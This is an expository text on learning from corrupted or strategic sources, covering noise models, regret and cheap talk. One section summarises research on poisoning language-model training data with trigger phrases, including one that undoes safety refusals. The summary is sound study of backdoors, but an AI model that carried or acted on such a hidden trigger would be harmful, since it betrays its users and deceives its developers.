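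Diochnos shows that the learner needs no more data than before if chance still selects 10% of the labels but a hostile source now decides whether to falsify each selected label. This is because a bad rule differs from the correct one only on the travellers it gets wrong. For those travellers, true labels favour the correct rule and false labels favour the bad one. The source therefore does the most damage by falsifying every label it controls there, which has the same effect as random errors at a rate of 10%.

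Whether supervised learning can tolerate false labels depends on their share within each kind of case. If officers find some travellers harder to judge than others, which theorists call Massart noise, the correct rule will still fit the labels best, provided that the labels for every kind of traveller are right more often than not. A low overall error rate doesn't ensure this. A labeler who lies only when it is advantageous could falsify most of the labels for one uncommon kind of traveller and still be right 95% of the time.

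In 1985 Valiant considered a more powerful source. It still controls a random selection of the examples, but it can replace both the traveller and the label with anything. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below *e* if the source controls at least a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) of the examples. For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

Their proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner. Diochnos gives a simpler version, which also applies to the customs official. Suppose 90% of travellers are tourists, who never smuggle, and 10% are couriers. Either all couriers are smugglers or none are. The adversary knows which is true, and whenever it gets the chance, it plants a record of a courier with the wrong label. Out of 1,100 records, 1,000 are honest and 100 are planted.

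| The truth | Tourists marked "innocent" | Couriers marked "smuggler" | Couriers marked "innocent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All couriers smuggle | 900 | 100 (true) | 100 (planted) |
| No couriers smuggle | 900 | 100 (planted) | 100 (true) |

The official sees the same records in both cases. He can tell from the contradictory labels that something is wrong, but not which half is false. Any fixed rule will be wrong about every courier in one of the two cases, an error of 10%. Collecting more records won't help, because the proportions will stay the same. In general, honest couriers make up a share *e*(1 − *f*) of the records and planted ones a share *f*, and these shares are equal when *f* is *e*/(1 + *e*). An adversary that controls a larger share of the records can fill the surplus with honest ones.

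Kearns and Li allow the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner's internal state, but this adversary only needs to know the correct label and repeat one false label. The tolerable share of malicious examples also shrinks as the target error falls. To reach 1% error, the learner can tolerate only a share below about 0.99%. If the false labels are random instead, it can reach 1% error at any rate of false labels below one half, given enough data.

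A learner can do better by choosing at random than by following a fixed rule. If the official tosses a coin for each courier, the expected error is 5% whichever situation is real. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that coin tosses can halve the lowest guaranteed error in general, and that a learner can achieve this with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc also points out that the argument against fixed rules depends on a single item appearing repeatedly, and that a fixed rule can do about as well as coin tosses when no item is common. Random choice also protected the rats that played against a predictor, although they were hiding their next move, while the official is only hedging between two possible truths.

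One-sided feedback makes the learner far more vulnerable to false labels. Suppose the official sees only the files of people marked as smugglers. There are 21 rare kinds of traveller, and 20 of them smuggle. Of 20,000 correctly marked files, 18,000 show ordinary smugglers and 100 show each of the 20 rare kinds that smuggle. If another 100 files show wrongly marked travellers of the innocent kind, all 21 kinds look alike. The official can't exclude them all without missing 10% of smugglers, and can't tell which one is innocent. If most innocent travellers are of that kind, the resulting rule may accuse nearly all of them.

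Only 0.5% of these files are false, but Kearns and Li show that learning can fail at that error rate even when the errors are random. With files on innocent travellers, the official would have had a way to recognise them. For the same reason, a pupil who hears only about successes can't check them against failures.

### When the adversary sees the data first

In Valiant's model, the adversary can add false couriers but can't choose to remove true ones. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) drops this restriction. Its adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. Suppose couriers make up 20% of travellers. In 1,000 records, the adversary finds the 200 couriers and reverses the labels of 100. The records again look the same whether or not couriers smuggle, but a fixed rule now risks an error of 20%, twice the share of false records.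 To guarantee an error of about 10%, the official would have to keep the share of false records to 5%.

The table compares four sources that can each corrupt 10% of the examples, assuming that the learner has unlimited data and that the correct rule is among the candidates.

| How examples become false | Lowest error a fixed rule can guarantee | Lowest error with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance reverses the labels | close to 0 | close to 0 |
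| Chance picks the examples and an adversary decides whether to reverse each label | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Chance picks the examples and an adversary replaces them | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| An adversary picks the examples and replaces them | 20% | 15% |

If the adversary in the last row could change only labels, coin tosses would bring the error down to 10%. It can do more harm by also replacing travellers, because this distorts how common each kind appears to be. Blanc shows that a learner can still get down to 10% if it knows how common each kind really is. An uncorrupted sample of travellers is enough for this, even without labels. The customs office could therefore benefit from an accurate passenger list, even if the list doesn't show who smuggles.

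These limits apply to learners with unlimited computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the last two rows for programs that have to finish in a reasonable time. If a program has to work for any distribution of examples, a problem that can be learned despite one kind of adversary can essentially be learned despite the other, with some loss of accuracy. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap between the shares of corrupted examples that can be tolerated can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, a fast program can learn some problems with a given share of malicious examples, but not with a hundredth of that share if a nasty adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Part of the reason is that contradictory labels for the same item can reveal a malicious adversary's tampering,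 whereas a nasty adversary can avoid the contradiction by removing the true example.

People can also mislead a classifier without falsifying any labels. If smugglers find out that officials stop nervous travellers with large suitcases, they can carry small ones and take a sedative. The training records were all true, but smugglers no longer match them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats this as a game in which a Jury publishes a rule and a Contestant spends money or effort altering its features to get a better verdict. The paper shows that finding a nearly optimal rule can be NP-hard even if the Jury starts with correct labels for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, even these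 can be too hard to find in a reasonable time. Better labels wouldn't solve this problem, because people change their features in response to the rule.

### Poisoned documents in language models

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. The text itself supplies the right answers, so anyone whose web page ends up in the collection supplies both an example and its label. Computer scientists call it data poisoning when someone plants text there to change what the model learns. (People who rate a model's answers can mislead it too, but with false preferences.)

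Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so attacking them would seem harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Of these, 36 trained on an amount of text proportional to their size. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and ordinary text without it.

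The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Among the models trained on text in proportion to their size, that was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's text, the attacker would have had to plant about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

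The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another, they poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether a trigger could undo the refusals. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

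This doesn't contradict the PAC limits, which concern average error. If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt out of a million, failing every time it appears adds only 0.0001 percentage points to a model's average error. Kearns and Li note that a learner can ignore very unlikely examples because they add so little error. But that holds only if such examples stay unlikely after training. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt, so the prompts the model receives in use no longer follow the training distribution.

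The customs example suggests why adding clean text helps so little. Suppose 250 false records show travellers with a certain rare badge as innocent, and no honest record mentions the badge. The false records are a tiny share of the total, but they are the official's only evidence about the badge. Another million honest records would improve the official's rule for other travellers without changing how it treats those with the badge.

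This is only a partial explanation for language models. It doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text, and that larger models may learn more from each example. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger, which we would not expect from the badge example. A neural network can apparently forget something it learned even when nothing in its new data contradicts it.

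The figure of 250 documents also comes from narrow conditions. Writing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and harder ones, such as taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, might need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial system. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that companies put models through before release, so they don't claim to have shown a complete attack on a working product.

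Testers who measure average accuracy are unlikely to notice this kind of poisoning, because they would have to try the trigger phrase by chance. But an attacker who plants documents on the web is weaker in one respect than the adversaries in the theory, which can adapt to the learner's internal state. The attacker has to commit to the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

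## Does a guarantee against the worst case protect a learner from a strategic source?

Some sources, unlike someone who plants poisoned documents, can respond while the learner is still learning, as a drongo does when it changes its call. Computer scientists study this situation in online learning, where a learner makes one decision after another and gets feedback after each. They have found algorithms that do almost as well as the best single option, even if an opponent chooses the feedback. This guarantee doesn't fully protect the learner from a strategic source, because it can hold even while the source lies to the learner, punishes it for past choices, or predicts its choices and profits from them.

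### Following the best adviser

Suppose a farmer decides each evening whether to cover her seedlings against frost. She can ask three forecasters, but she doesn't know which of them are any good. Her regret at the end of the season is her total loss minus that of the forecaster who did best overall. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

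A learner who always follows the forecaster with the best record doesn't get this guarantee. An opponent who knows her rule can make that forecaster wrong every night. With two forecasters, the learner would be wrong every night, while each forecaster would be wrong only about half the time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that every rule without randomness has this weakness. The rats that faced a predicting computer avoided this weakness by choosing at random, but they also stopped learning.

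An algorithm called Hedge chooses at random and learns as well. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), it goes back to Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm of 1994 and a 1997 paper by Freund and Schapire. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the steps:

1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. Pick one at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and follow the advice.
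3. See how much each forecaster lost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each weight by *e*^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that forecaster's loss and η is the learning rate. Then go back to step 2.

In the table, a wrong forecast is a loss of 1 and η is 0.69, so each mistake halves a forecaster's weight.

| Night | Chance of following A, B, C | Who is wrong | Farmer's chance of being wrong | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
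| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | A and B | 67% | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 2 | 25%, 25%, 50% | B | 25% | 0.5, 0.25, 1 |
| 3 | 29%, 14%, 57% | C | 57% | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 |

The farmer expects 1.49 mistakes over the three nights. A and C made one each, so her regret is 0.49. She can't fall far behind the best forecaster, because the total weight shrinks whenever she expects a loss, and the total can never drop below the best forecaster's own weight. With *N* forecasters, *T* rounds and a learning rate of √(8 ln *N* / *T*), her expected regret is at most

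√((*T*/2) ln *N*)

as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports. For three forecasters and 10,000 nights, that is 74 mistakes. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, including one chosen by an opponent who knows her current weights but not her next random draw. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that some opponents can make Hedge's regret this large.

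Often the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose. Someone who eats at one restaurant doesn't find out how dinner would have been at the others. Theorists call this a bandit problem. Exp3, a standard algorithm for it, runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides the loss it observes by its probability of choosing that option, and records zero for the other options. If it had a 10% chance of choosing an option and loses 1, it records a loss of 10. These estimates are right on average.

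A learner that sees less feedback learns more slowly. Exp3's regret is at most √(2*TN* ln *N*), according to the standard analysis in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023). With ten options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 679, compared with 107 for Hedge. Over a million rounds, Exp3's bound is still less than 0.7% of the number of rounds.

### Low regret on false reports

Both bounds apply to the losses that the learner observes. Suppose the source inverts every report about the lotteries from the earlier experiment, which pay 75% and 25% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected regret on the reported losses is at most 59. The reports make the better lottery look worse by an average of 0.5 a round, so the learner can expect to choose it on at most about 118 rounds. It can therefore expect to choose the worse lottery on at least about 9,882 rounds and win at least about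 4,940 fewer prizes than if it had always chosen the better one.

More rounds don't help the learner. Over a million rounds, its measured regret is at most 589, but its true loss is nearly 500,000. An algorithm with a lower regret bound would lose slightly more, because it would settle on the bad lottery sooner.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the learner observes the same payoffs it receives. A learner that sees only reports can't discover the inversion by checking its regret. (Even if the outcomes are real, an expert may misreport on purpose, and Bayraktar (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, finds that the basic algorithm cannot resist this.)

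### Other choices would have drawn other losses

Regret compares the learner with a fixed option on the same sequence of losses. This makes sense for frost, which comes whatever the farmer does, but less sense for a source that reacts to the learner.

Suppose a pupil writes an essay each week on either history or science. If her first essay is on history, the examiner fails every later essay, whatever its subject. Otherwise he passes everything. A pupil who starts with history will fail all year and have no regret, because in any week a science essay would have failed too. If she had started with science, she would have passed every time.

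Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed a measure called policy regret to deal with this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It compares the learner's loss with what the learner would have lost if it had stuck to one option from the start and the source had reacted to that. They proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every source. A learner facing two options must have at least a 50% chance of choosing one of them first, and the examiner can punish that choice. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected policy regret is then about 5,000 or more, although its ordinary regret is zero.

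A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making all its options worse. If one action always provokes the source into making every option equally bad on the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action will have almost no regret. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm has learned only "how to make its competitors look bad".

A learner can do better if the source has a short memory. If the examiner reacts only to the last few essays, the pupil can stay with one subject for a batch of weeks, treat the average mark as a single result, and use Exp3 to choose the subject for the next batch. Only the first few marks in each batch depend on what she did before it. With a suitable batch length, her policy regret grows with *T*^(2/3) instead of the square root of *T*. To cut her average regret to a tenth, she needs 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times.

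*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that no bandit algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Showing the pupil the marks she would have got on the other subject would not guarantee a better rate either. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that a source with a short memory can force the same rate on a learner that sees every option's loss.

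Policy regret can also set too low a standard. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers options that are self-interested, such as two contractors competing for a client's jobs. Each job is worth 1 to the first contractor and 0.8 to the second, and whoever gets it decides how much of that to pass on to the client. If they compete, the first can win nearly all the work by passing on slightly more than 0.8, which leaves it about 0.2 a round. If neither passes on anything and the client uses Exp3, each will get about half the jobs, so the first will keep an average of about 0.5 a round and the second about 0.4.

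The client then has no regret, since both contractors paid nothing. Always hiring the same contractor wouldn't have earned it more, because a contractor that is sure of the work has no reason to share. Braverman and colleagues prove that contractors can sustain a similar arrangement against any low-regret algorithm, provided that their values are close enough. If the client starts to favour one of them, the other can win back work by paying in full. The proof shows that neither contractor gains much by breaking the arrangement, but not that they would find it, and there may be other stable arrangements in which the client earns more.

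### Selling to a predictable buyer

A source can also profit from a no-regret learner while acting alone and without lying. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes a seller who offers one item a day to a buyer whose bidding program learns from past results. In the paper's worked example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer on half of the days, 0.5 on a quarter, and 1 on the rest. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 300 on average over 1,200 days.

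Hedge and standard versions of Exp3 are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an option whose total payoff so far is well behind the best one. The buyer keeps separate totals for each of the three values. For the first 600 days, the seller gives the item free to anyone who bids 1, and then charges the full 1 for the same bid.

| Value to the buyer | Gain per free day | Gain per day at a price of 1 | When the buyer stops |
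|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | After day 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | At the very end |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

The seller earns 1 a day from day 601 to day 800, and 1 on half of the remaining 400 days, for a total of 400. The buyer has no regret, because for each value it does at least as well as it would have by always buying or never buying. With more bidding options and careful timing, the seller can take almost all of the 600 that the items are worth to the buyer. At a fixed price of 0.25, the buyer would have kept 300 of that.

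The free items are bait, like the grain that the researcher scattered before shutting the cage. Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer cannot know whether the high prices are permanent or temporary, so continuing to overpay is less foolish than it looks. If the high prices were temporary, a buyer that gave up at the first one would miss the bargains that followed.

Refusing to bid more than the item is worth gives the buyer only partial protection. The seller can charge whatever the buyer bids, rejecting every bid below 0.5 for the first 400 days and then accepting 0.25 as well. On days when the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 0.5 to the end because that bid has built up a large lead. The seller earns 350.

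These theorems are about programs of a certain type and aren't evidence that any seller has used such a scheme. Braverman and colleagues call the free-then-expensive auction unnatural, though they consider the auction with a falling minimum bid natural. They also cite earlier research in which most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were consistent with no-regret learning, a broader category than mean-based learning.

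### Regret about particular choices

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the analysis to any repeated game between a learner and an "optimiser" that knows its opponent is learning. They compare the optimiser's payoff per round with the Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner pick its best reply. Under mild assumptions, an optimiser can always get about this much against a no-regret learner. In some games it can get much more, as in this slightly simplified version of their example, where each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's.

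| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

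Now suppose the learner uses Hedge for 1,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. By halfway, Left's total payoff is slightly above zero and Middle's has fallen to −500. After the switch, Left's total soon drops below zero, while Middle's takes all 500 rounds to return to zero. Right's total stays at zero throughout, so the learner plays Right for nearly the whole second half, and the optimiser collects almost 1,000.

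The learner finishes with about zero, as it would have by always playing Middle or always playing Right, so it has no regret. But on almost every round when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 1. A stricter measure, swap regret, is how much more the learner could have earned by replacing each option with another on every round when it chose that option. Here the learner's swap regret is nearly 500.

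An optimiser can't get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Braverman and colleagues propose a similar remedy for the buyer. On days when the item is worth 0.5, the buyer also considers how it would have done by copying its own behaviour on days when the item is worth 0.25. On those days, it stopped buying after day 800. In the long run, a seller facing such a buyer can't earn more than it would by charging the best fixed price.

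Having no swap regret protects a learner that faces the optimiser alone, but it may not protect several learners at once. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example with two learners, each of which has no swap regret and earns a reward for matching the optimiser's choice between two actions. The optimiser earns a reward when the learners disagree. If the optimiser favoured one action, both learners would learn to play it and would therefore agree. By alternating, the optimiser can keep both learners uncertain, and because they choose independently, they will often disagree.

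Swap regret also wouldn't help the lottery player or the pupil, because the learner still calculates it from the reports it received and the losses its own behaviour provoked.

### A limited budget for false rewards

In many applications, most rewards are genuine but someone falsifies a few. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) models this with a budget, *C*, the total amount by which an adversary can alter the rewards. One of its examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertising platform learns to show it less.

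In the lottery example, a budget of *C* means that false reports can make the learner's own total look at most *C* too high and the better lottery's at most *C* too low. Hedge's true regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 59 + 2*C*. With a hundred false reports, that limit is 259. The bound is useless when the budget is 10,000, which is enough to invert every report.

Hedge and Exp3, when tuned for the worst case, learn more slowly than they need to on honest data. A faster method tries each option in turn and permanently drops any whose average reward is clearly lower than another's. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*. But an adversary who falsifies a few early rewards can make the learner drop the best option.

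Lykouris and colleagues solve this by running a fast and a slow copy of the method together. If *C* is 100, the learner consults the slow copy in about one round in 100, chosen at random, so the slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average. The fast copy makes most of the choices, but it must drop any option the slow copy drops. A learner that doesn't know *C* can run a series of copies, consulting each about half as often as the one before.

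In their original bound, the regret due to corruption was *C* multiplied by several other factors. Gupta, Koren and Talwar reduced this in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019). *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) gives their bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, as *KC* plus the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior options, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is how far an option's average reward falls short of the best. If the learner sees every option's reward, a version of Hedge with a shrinking learning rate does better still. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) shows that its regret is proportional to (ln *N*)/Δ + *C*, even if the learner doesn't know *C*.

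The learner can't avoid a loss proportional to *C*. If one option always gives a reward and another never does, an adversary can make them look identical for the first *C* rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it will lose about *C*/2.

A stronger adversary waits to see which option the learner has chosen before altering the reward. Exp3 is vulnerable to this because of how it corrects for rare choices. If it chooses an option 1% of the time, it multiplies the rewards it sees there by 100, including any false ones. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies this problem for options described by *d* features. Its algorithm has regret of about √(*dT* ln *K*) + *dC*, the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but the learner has to know the budget *C*.

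Knowing *C* matters a great deal against strong adversaries. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a result for learners that don't know *C*. If such a learner's regret on honest data is at most *R*, an adversary with a budget of only about *R*/*d* can make it lose a fixed share of its reward for as long as it plays. Improving the learner's performance on honest data therefore reduces the number of false rewards the adversary needs to cause this loss.

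A fixed budget suits an outsider who controls a few bots better than it suits a regular source, whose occasional lies add up. A tutor who gives false praise in one comment out of ten has used a budget of 1,000 after 10,000 comments and 10,000 after 100,000. Because *C* grows in proportion to the number of comments, a bound that includes it allows the pupil to keep losing at the same rate forever.

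### Hostile sources and self-interested ones

Regret guarantees give the most protection when the rewards are real and the source's gain is always the learner's loss. Deng and colleagues prove that in such games an optimiser can't get more than its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner. The seller could do better than the best fixed price because trade can benefit both sides, which gave it something to offer the buyer at first and a reason to offer it. A purely hostile source would not want the buyer's money, so theorists who plan only for hostility can overlook the danger of early generosity.

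Assuming the worst can also make a learner's position look more hopeless than it is. The examiner who never forgives a history essay gains nothing from his grudge, but a contractor wants to be hired again, and the client can use this. In the method that Braverman and colleagues propose, the client first asks each contractor what a job is worth, with payments that reward accurate answers. The client then hires the contractor that reports the highest value, on condition that the contractor passes on the second-highest value each round. A contractor that ever passes on less loses the work for good.

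With jobs worth 1 and 0.8, the client would receive about 0.8 a round, whereas a client using Exp3 might get nothing. No method can guarantee more than the second-highest value. But this method works only if the contractors care about their earnings, since a contractor that only wanted to harm the client would ignore the threat of losing work. It also fails if the values change later, because the client asks about them only at the start.

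## Can a learner get the truth from a source with its own goals?

The client in the last example got accurate answers from two contractors because the payments rewarded accuracy. Many learners can't set payments and can only ask. A source with its own goals will tell them some of the truth if its interests overlap with theirs, and economists have worked out how much. To get more, a learner needs a rule that makes honesty the source's best policy, and every such rule requires something the learner may not have.

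### When talk is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a better-informed sender whose goals differ from the receiver's will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a tutor knows how many lessons his pupil needs before her exam, while she knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She wants to take exactly as many as she needs, and he wants her to take five more. Each has a loss proportional to the square of the difference between the number she takes and the number they want her to take. Dividing the numbers of lessons by 100 puts her need between 0 and 1 and makes the gap between their wishes, *b*, equal to 1/20.

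The tutor can't credibly name an exact number. If the pupil believed him, he would add five, and if she subtracted five to correct for this, he would add ten. But he can credibly say which of a few broad categories the number falls into.

| What the tutor says | Lessons the pupil needs (0 to 1 scale) | Lessons she takes |
|---|---|---|
| "A few" | 0 to 13 (0 to 0.13) | 7 |
| "Some" | 13 to 47 (0.13 to 0.47) | 30 |
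| "Many" | 47 to 100 (0.47 to 1) | 73 |

The pupil takes the middle of whichever range she hears. If she needs 13.3 lessons, the tutor would like her to take 18.3. That is halfway between 6.7 and 30, the numbers she would take after hearing "a few" and "some", so he has no preference between the two. If she needs fewer, he prefers "a few", and if she needs more, he prefers "some". The same holds at the second cut-off, where she needs 46.7 and he would like her to take 51.7.

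For the cut-offs to balance like this, each category has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 20 lessons. The three widths are 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3. A fourth category would need widths of at least 0, 20, 40 and 60, which add up to more than 100, so three is the most the tutor can use. If he wanted only one extra lesson, he could use seven categories. If he wanted 25 or more, he couldn't tell her anything informative.

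Three categories are the best the pupil can hope for, but she may get less. If she ignores the tutor, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and she is then right to ignore him. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself is correct.)

The tutor loses by this too. If he could commit to telling the exact truth, the pupil would always take five fewer lessons than he wanted. Without that commitment, the number she takes typically differs from the number he wants by about 14 lessons (root mean square), so he would welcome a rule that kept him honest.

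### Hiding evidence and inventing it

One such rule lets the source keep quiet but not lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) divides most theories of direct communication into those that allow only withholding and those that let the source lie without penalty. Suppose a tutor wants his pupil to think well of her work, and he can show or hide her mock exam mark but not alter it. If she assumes a hidden mark is average, he will show any mark above average. She should then take a hidden mark to be below average, so he gains by showing the better of those marks too. This reasoning repeats until he would hide only the worst possible mark, so she can work out her mark from his silence.

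Ertac, Koçkesen and Ozdemir (2016), in *The Role of Verifiability and Privacy in the Strategic Provision of Performance Feedback*, compared the two cases in an experiment with 132 people, in groups of one "principal" and two "agents". The agents did two minutes of sums or verbal puzzles and passed if they reached a randomly chosen target. The principal saw who had passed and could give feedback. Each agent then stated their chance of passing a second round, and a higher stated chance made them more likely to play that round instead of taking a lottery. The principal earned a bonus only if both agents played, so she wanted both to feel confident regardless of how they had done.

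The table shows how far agents changed their stated chance, in percentage points.

| Who gave the feedback | Agents who had passed | Agents who had failed |
|---|---|---|
| A computer, always truthfully | +8.1 | −9.1 |
| The principal, privately, with no lying | +6.8 | −5.4 |
| The principal, in front of both agents, with no lying | +4.8 | −4.3 |
| The principal, privately, with lying allowed | +1.1 | +0.2 |
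| The principal, in front of both agents, with lying allowed | +0.2 | +0.8 |

When principals could lie, agents learned nothing detectable about how they had done, even though many principals didn't lie. In private, principals told 54% of the agents who had failed that they had passed, told 34% the truth and said nothing to the other 12%. No principal told a successful agent that they had failed, so all 17 reports of failure were true. Yet agents who received one lowered their stated chance of success by an average of only 0.2 points. Agents were right to doubt reports of success, since only 30 of the 57 were true, but they should have given reports of failure more weight, because a principal had nothing to gain from inventing one. People in the lottery experiment by Vidal-Perez and colleagues made a similar mistake by giving too little weight to bad news.

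Agents also read too little into silence. When principals could withhold results in private but not lie, they withheld 29, of which 28 were failures. Agents lowered their stated probability by 3.3 points when a result was withheld, a drop that could be due to chance, compared with 7.6 points after a reported failure. A principal could therefore benefit from withholding a failure, although in theory silence should lower the agent's estimate as much as a reported failure does.

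Ertac and colleagues can explain most of this by assuming that lying bothers some people more than others and that some agents take every message at face value. They built that version of their model to fit results that the simpler version could not explain, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. It does explain why praise was more convincing when the other agent was criticised. When principals could lie in front of both agents, praise raised an agent's stated chance by 13.8 points if the other agent was told of a failure, but by only 1.6 if both were praised. A principal who criticises one agent lowers her own chance of a bonus, which makes her praise for the other more believable. However, only a handful of agents were praised while the other was told of a failure.

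### Paying for accurate forecasts

If the learner will eventually see the outcome, she can pay the source according to how accurate it was, but the formula matters. Suppose a tutor thinks his pupil has a 0.7 chance of passing an exam. He reports a probability *p* that she will pass, and after the exam she pays him in proportion to a score. A linear score is the probability he gave to what happened. A quadratic score is 1 − (1 − *p*)² if she passes and 1 − *p*² if she fails.

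| Tutor's report | Expected linear score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear score sounds fair, but it pays the tutor to claim certainty. With the quadratic score, he does best by reporting exactly what he believes. If his belief is *q*, his expected score is

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

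The source controls only the last term, which is zero when the source is honest. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest report always has a higher expected score than any other.

They also describe how to construct such rules. An honest tutor's expected quadratic score, plotted against his belief, is a U-shaped curve that is 1 at either end and 0.75 in the middle. Each possible report corresponds to a straight line showing the expected score for that report at each belief he might hold. The line touches the curve where his belief equals the report and lies below it everywhere else, so he does best by reporting his actual belief. Every strictly convex curve, meaning one that always bends upwards, produces a strictly proper rule in this way, and apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly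 proper rule comes from such a curve.

The payment also has to outweigh whatever else the source wants. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) cites evidence that weather forecasters who serve the public deliberately overstate low chances of rain, for example reporting 25% instead of 5%, because people dislike unexpected rain. Under the quadratic rule, that exaggeration would lower a forecaster's expected score by only 0.04, a loss the forecaster may accept to avoid complaints.

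Suppose the tutor gains £0.50 in extra lessons for each percentage point he adds to the pupil's reported chance, while a full point of score is worth £250. He then does best by adding ten percentage points to his true belief. Reducing the exaggeration to one point would require score payments ten times as large. A pupil who knows both sums can more cheaply subtract the ten points herself. The tutor won't respond by adding more, as he would with cheap talk, because any further exaggeration costs him more than it earns. This stops working when his belief is above 90%, because he can't report a chance higher than 100%.

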